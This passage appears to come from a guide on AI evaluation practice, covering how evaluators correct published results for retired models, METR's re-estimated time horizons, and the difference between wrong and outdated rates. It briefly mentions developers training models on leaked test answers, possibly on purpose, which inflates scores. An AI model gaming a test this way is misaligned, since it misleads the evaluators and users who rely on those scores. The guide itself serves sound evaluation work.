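An evaluator can correct a retired model's rate unless the correction requires new answers from the model. METR's March correction covered every model on its chart, including old versions of GPT-4, because the mistake was in the analysis and METR still had the results of each attempt.

A change to the test itself is harder to apply to old models. In January 2026, before that fix, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new software. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. For o1-preview and one version of GPT-4, it used runs of the new tasks that it had made with the old software before the developer retired those models. An evaluator who learns that a model is about to be retired can likewise run any test she may want to repeat while the model is still available.

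METR published the old and new estimates in one table and left a blank where it had no new estimate. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These changes came mostly from the new tasks and from chance. It is therefore risky to compare a retired model's old result with a current model's new one, because much of the difference may come from the change of test. When METR needed figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to draw a long-term trend, it used the old estimates and labelled them as old.

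An evaluator may find, after publishing a comparison of two models' vulnerability rates, that Model X had web search in the test and Model Y didn't. If Model X has since been retired, she can't repair the comparison and should withdraw it. She can keep Model X's own rate, with a note that web search was on. She shouldn't replace it with a rate for Model X's successor, which is a different system.

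The developer may still have a copy of the retired model and offer to run the prompts itself. The offer is worth accepting if the evaluator can watch the test and receive every answer, since the developer has the most to gain from a lower rate. Open models are easier to retest because anyone who saved a copy can do it.

### Wrong or out of date?

Suppose that Model X's February version did fail on 30% of prompts, and an update in May reduced its rate to 12%. The published 30% is still correct for the February version. The evaluator should add a note with the date of the update and, if she has tested the new version, its rate. She shouldn't call the note a correction, because that would suggest that she had made a mistake and that the earlier danger had never existed.

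Developers and evaluators both have reasons to blur the difference between a wrong rate and an outdated one. A developer whose product has improved may ask for a "correction" to get rid of the old rate. If the grader was faulty and the model has also changed, an evaluator may find it less embarrassing to publish a new rate and let readers assume that the update explains the fall. A published rate needs correcting if it was wrong for the tested system on the day of the test. The evaluator must then publish a correction, even if nobody uses that version any more.

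A test can also go out of date. Once its answers are public, developers may train new models on them, by accident or on purpose, which makes those models' scores unreliable. Results for models trained before the answers came out aren't affected. A broken task, however, can distort every score, including the earliest. An evaluator who retires a test should therefore say whether its answers became public or its tasks were broken, so that readers know whether they can still use the old results.

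Sometimes a test becomes too easy or too hard to measure the newest models. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Tests of safeguards can have a similar problem when every new model resists a fixed set of old attacks and scores zero. The evaluator can leave those zeros in her table, but she should warn readers that they no longer show which model is safest.
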